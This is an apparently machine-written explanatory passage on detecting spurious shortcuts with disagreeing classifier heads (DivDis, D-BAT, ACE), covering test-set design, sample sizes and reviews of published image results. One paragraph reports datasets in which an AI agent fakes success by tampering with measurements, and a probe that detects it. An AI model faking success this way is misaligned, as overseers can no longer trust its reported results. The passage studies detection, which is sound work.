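Suppose an engineer labels 16 random conflicting images. With two possible labels, exactly one of the two heads is right about each image. If the shape head is right on all 16, the system can start answering with it. Some risk remains, because a head that is wrong on 17% of conflicts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right. At a mix rate of 0.1, those errors would affect 1.7% of all images.

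If shape is right on 10 of the 16 labeled images and brightness on the other 6, neither head is reliable. Following shape would probably produce about 38 errors on the 100 conflicting images, so the system should continue to abstain on them. A 10–6 split could happen if many handles are turned away from the camera, or if the label depends on a third cue that neither head has learned. The 16 labels would then be more useful for training another classifier than for choosing between these two.

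Labelling only the images where the heads disagree can't reveal the ones where both are wrong in the same way. If both heads used brightness in slightly different ways, they could disagree on a few odd photographs and still label every dim mug a bowl. Labelling a random sample of target images would expose this, so it is useful even after active querying has picked a head. If one kind of error affects a tenth of the target images, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

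Some conflicts have no single right answer. One of the images that Rubinstein and colleagues' ensemble disagreed on most is officially labelled "cowboy hat", but its drawing style makes "comic book" equally valid. Asking for another label would only show which convention the labeller prefers. The system should report both labels unless the people who set the task decide which one they want.

Target data can also change again after the engineer has chosen a head. If a shop starts selling mugs without handles, the shape head may label them bowls. The rejected brightness head would disagree about the brightly lit ones, so it is worth keeping to check whether the two heads disagree more often than they used to. With DivDis this requires one extra layer, but with D-BAT it means running a second network on every image.

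## Testing whether the warnings can be trusted

Before anyone relies on a system's warnings, its engineers should test them on images for which they know both the correct label and the value of each suspected cue. If the cues are completely correlated in the source data, held-out source images cannot be used for this test because none of them contain conflicting cues.

### Building the test set

For the mug classifier, the engineers could photograph 60 dim mugs, 60 bright bowls, 60 bright mugs and 60 dim bowls. An audit of the source data shows which cues to vary in this way. Staging the photographs is often quicker than waiting for conflicts to turn up. At a mix rate of 10%, a random sample needs about 600 labelled target images to include 60 conflicts, and at 1% it needs about 6,000. Looking for conflicts only where the heads disagree would be faster but would ruin the test, because it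 would find only conflicts the system has already caught.

Sixty pictures of one mug provide much less evidence than one picture each of 60 mugs, and the same is true of patients. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026), a comparison of chest X-ray classifiers, uses 25,596 test images from only 2,797 patients, about nine each, and never divides a patient's images between the training and test data. *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (2026) uses a significance test that assumes independent cases, so it includes only one study per patient in that test, which leaves 56.6% of the test set.

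Unclear images should form a separate group, so that flagging them doesn't count as catching conflicts. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-rays with their readers' reasoning, readers disagreed about findings 31.8% of the time on average across 300 test images.

The test labels also need checking. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On one large collection, agreement was 0.62 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.11 for lung opacity. If there are two possible labels, a system is wrong on 2.3% of the images it answers, and the test labels are independently wrong on 2%, the measured error would be about 4.2%, with almost half of it coming from the labels.

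Finally, the test set has to stay out of training and tuning, so the engineers shouldn't use it as unlabelled data, to choose a head or to set the threshold. Suppose they tried 20 settings on a test set with 60 conflicts, and each setting really misses 10% of conflicts. If the settings' mistakes were independent, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one missed no more than two of the 60. By choosing that setting, the engineers would report a miss rate of about 3% or less for a system that misses 10%.

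### What to count

Suppose the system flags these images:

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dim mugs | 60 | 54 |
| Bright bowls | 60 | 42 |
| Bright mugs | 60 | 2 |
| Dim bowls | 60 | 4 |

The warning system catches 80% of the conflicts and raises false alarms on 5% of the ordinary images. It misses 10% of the dim mugs but 30% of the bright bowls, so the engineers should report the two kinds of conflict separately.

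Coverage and the error rate among accepted answers need to be recalculated for the mix rate expected in use, because half the test images are conflicting and the share in use may be far lower. At a mix rate of 10%, this system matches the medium threshold in the earlier example, with 87.5% coverage and a 2.3% error rate. At 30%, coverage would fall to 72.5% and the error rate would rise to 8.3%, although the warning rule would catch the same share of conflicts. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the mix rate.

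*Learning from Disagreement* (2025) divides its results in a similar way for medical segmentation, the task of outlining structures in a scan. It scores regions where experts disagree separately from regions where they agree, on the grounds that varied predictions where experts agree make a model less reliable.

The engineers should also count disagreements on actual images rather than infer them from a low training loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that common losses for maximising disagreement are inconsistent, so minimising them, even with unlimited data, doesn't guarantee the greatest possible disagreement. D-BAT's objective is related to these losses.

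### What a sample size buys

If the system misses a share $m$ of conflicts, it has a probability of $(1-m)^n$ of missing none in $n$ independent ones. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Conflicts tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

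So a system that catches all 60 dim mugs may still miss up to one in twenty. If it misses three of the 60, that limit rises to about 12%. These figures assume the images are independent. If 60 medical images came from six patients, and the system always caught all of a patient's images or none, it could catch all 60 and still miss up to 39% of patients.

Whether 5% is good enough depends on the mix rate and how serious a mistake would be. At a mix rate of 10%, it means about five unflagged errors per 1,000 images.

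### Opponents of equal cost

A catch rate of 80% is impressive only if simpler systems catch less. The engineers should run the same test on an ordinary ensemble and a single network, giving each system the same computation and target labels. If D-BAT uses two networks, the ensemble should have two separately trained networks, and the single network should be about twice as large as one of them. All the systems should abstain on the same share of images, since a system can catch more conflicts by abstaining more often.

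The ordinary ensemble used for comparison has to consist of separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble saves computation by sharing most weights among its members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that four such members trained on handwritten digits hardly ever disagreed, whether the test images were ordinary, shifted or unfamiliar, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially. Beating BatchEnsemble at catching conflicts would therefore prove little.

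Calibration can also distort the comparison. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* points out that part of the benefit of a learned rule for combining networks may come from recalibrating the probabilities. The single network should get the same recalibration before the gain is attributed to having several classifiers.

### An unexpected cue and a second shift

The engineers built the test around cues they already suspected, so it also needs a cue chosen by someone else. A colleague could put a small blue sticker on the table in every source photograph of a mug and in none of the bowls, without telling the people who train the classifiers. Shape, brightness and the sticker would then each separate mugs from bowls perfectly in the source data. The colleague's test set would contain all eight combinations of these cues in equal numbers.

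If the stickers in the original test set still matched the objects, a system with one head that relied on brightness and another that relied on the sticker would get a perfect score. The sticker head would give the right label every time and disagree with the brightness head on exactly the dim mugs and bright bowls. The system would fail only on a test set where the stickers didn't always match the shapes.

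The target data will also change after the first test, perhaps because of a new camera or another hospital. The engineers should then collect a new labelled set and run the test with the old threshold before adjusting anything. A second change can lower accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues averaged two D-BAT classifiers on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, and got 91.9% accuracy when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital. Accuracy was 85.9% when the unlabelled images came from another hospital, which was still better than the ordinary ensemble's 80.9%.

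### How the published experiments measure up

Most benchmarks for DivDis, D-BAT and ACE contain two known cues, and most experiments train two classifiers. This setup gives the method the number of explanations to look for, which an engineer with real data wouldn't know.

The papers also use true labels to decide which classifier counts. Daniels and colleagues match heads to cues with labelled test data, and Benoit and colleagues assume a perfect selector. Benoit and colleagues defend this by arguing that no selection method can help if none of the classifiers has learned the right rule. That is a fair reason when the question is whether training finds the rule. It leaves open whether a user could pick the classifier out, and accuracy after the choice is not a measure of warning quality. Suppose one head follows shape perfectly:

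| What the other head does | Accuracy of the best head | Conflicts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape too | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows brightness | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole ensemble to improve uncertainty estimates, but for their image experiments they report accuracy, not uncertainty. They could easily fill this gap by counting how often the heads disagree. The heads have already labelled test images from every combination of the two cues, and the count doesn't require knowing which head is which.

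The paper's closest test of the warnings uses language models. In two datasets, "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories", measurements can indicate success when an AI agent has faked it. A faked success is a conflicting input because the measurements don't match the real outcome. The best method, which probes a model for evidence of tampering, separated real from faked successes with an AUC of 0.985 on the first dataset and 0.961 on the second. ACE came within 0.01 of this method on the first dataset but trailed it on the second. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of conflict, which the designers knew about, and included no images.

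### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is a harder and more realistic case because nobody planted a shortcut in it. Hospitals stain and scan slides of lymph-node tissue differently, so a classifier can come to depend on how slides from its source hospitals look. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on 455,954 labelled images, along with unlabelled images from a hospital outside the source data.

DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the test images. Noisy Student, which retrains a network on its own labels for the unlabelled images, reached 86.7%, and four other methods that use unlabelled images scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. DivDis's lead over Noisy Student is about twice the spread between runs of either method. But Lee and colleagues took the figures for the competing methods from an earlier study, so differences in tuning may explain some of the lead.

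D-BAT's higher figure of 93.1% depended on unlabelled images from the test hospital. With the same unlabelled validation set that DivDis used, D-BAT reached 88.8%, and the difference between the two methods was within their variation.

D-BAT's gain may not have come from disagreement. The weight that worked best for the disagreement term was 0.000001, the smallest that Pagliardini and colleagues tried and a hundredth of the one they chose for Waterbirds. Their network, ResNet-50, also adjusts its internal scaling to the images it processes during training, so passing the new hospital's images through it could help on its own. A run with the same images and a weight of zero would show how much the disagreement contributes.

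Both results are accuracies, so they don't directly measure the warnings. Counting the conflicts caught would require labels for the stain or scanner cue in each image, and nobody has identified exactly which cue matters. Researchers could now measure coverage and errors among accepted answers, because these need only tumour labels. Some of those errors would come from faulty labels, since *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis* (2024) documents missing annotations, blurred boundaries and poor staining in the original slides.

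Later work has begun to evaluate confidence on this dataset. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) reports negative log-likelihood on unseen hospitals, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Its method had the best score on this measure and the highest accuracy of those compared. Negative log-likelihood is more informative than accuracy alone, although an average over all images can still hide a small group of confident errors.

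### Chest X-rays

The drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays are also a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain by only 0.020. To see how much of this gain came from having unlabelled images, Lee and colleagues trained a network on its own labels for those images (pseudo-labelling), which raised the AUC by 0.004. Most of the small gain therefore seems to come from DivDis.

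DivDis looks better on overall accuracy, which was 88.3% with standard training, 89.8% with pseudo-labelling and 93.4% with DivDis. But overall AUC was almost the same for pseudo-labelling (0.835) and DivDis (0.836), so the two methods ranked the X-rays about equally well. DivDis's higher accuracy probably comes from a better cut-off between "collapsed" and "not collapsed", which an engineer could adjust without a second head.

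An acceptance test would count how often the two heads disagreed on untreated patients with a collapsed lung, and how often they disagreed on everyone else. Lee and colleagues report neither figure. The labels would also need review, because software extracted them from written reports.

### When every explanation gives the same wrong label

No method based on disagreement can report an error that all its classifiers share. A standard identity makes this exact for squared error. If $M$ classifiers give a photograph probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ of "mug", with average $\bar p$, and $y$ is 1 for a mug and 0 for a bowl, then

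$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

The last term is the spread between the classifiers. *OPERA* (2026), a system that combines three kinds of network for biomedical images, uses a version of the identity to argue for variety among the classifiers. But agreement does not prove that the classifiers are accurate, because when the spread is zero, the ensemble's error equals the members' average error, which can be small or large. For a dim mug, if a brightness head gives a probability of 0.05 and a shape head gives 0.95, the spread is 0.2025 and the ensemble error is 0.25. If both heads give 0.05, the spread is zero and the error is 0.9025.

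This can happen even when the heads use different shortcuts. Suppose that in the sticker test one head relies on brightness and the other on the sticker. They disagree on half the test images, so the system abstains on those. On the other half, brightness and sticker agree, but in half of these cases shape indicates the other class, as with a dimly lit mug without a sticker. Half of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, no better than guessing, even though the heads have learned different cues, as the method is designed to ensure.

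D-BAT's worst-case argument doesn't prevent this. It shows that the first classifier's error rate is at most the rate at which it disagrees with the most different rule that fits the source data. In the sticker test, the bound holds even for the heads that training found, because the brightness head is wrong on half the images and the sticker head disagrees with it on half. But the bound limits only how many errors there are, not which images they occur on, and only half of the brightness head's errors are among the flagged images.

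Real cues are rarely so independent in the target data, so the damage will usually be smaller. This damage is also hard to estimate from disagreement. In *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space*, two branches of a chest X-ray system disagreed on 11.5% of label decisions. That figure limits the possible gain from always picking the right branch, but it doesn't measure how often both branches are wrong on the other 88.5%.

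Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT looks for the best rule among the few simplest ones, which leaves out an intended cue that is harder to learn than several shortcuts. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE's confident labels push each head's boundary into regions with few images, where they expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie too. But brightness and stickers would also divide the photographs into well-separated groups, and the same team concedes that disagreement alone may not produce the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues propose giving each classifier a different architecture and pretraining, so that different cues are easy for each one to learn. This could make shared errors rarer, but it can't rule them out.

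A new shortcut that misleads both heads in the same way does not change how often they disagree, so for as long as the system is in use, the engineers have to keep labelling random samples of the images it accepts.
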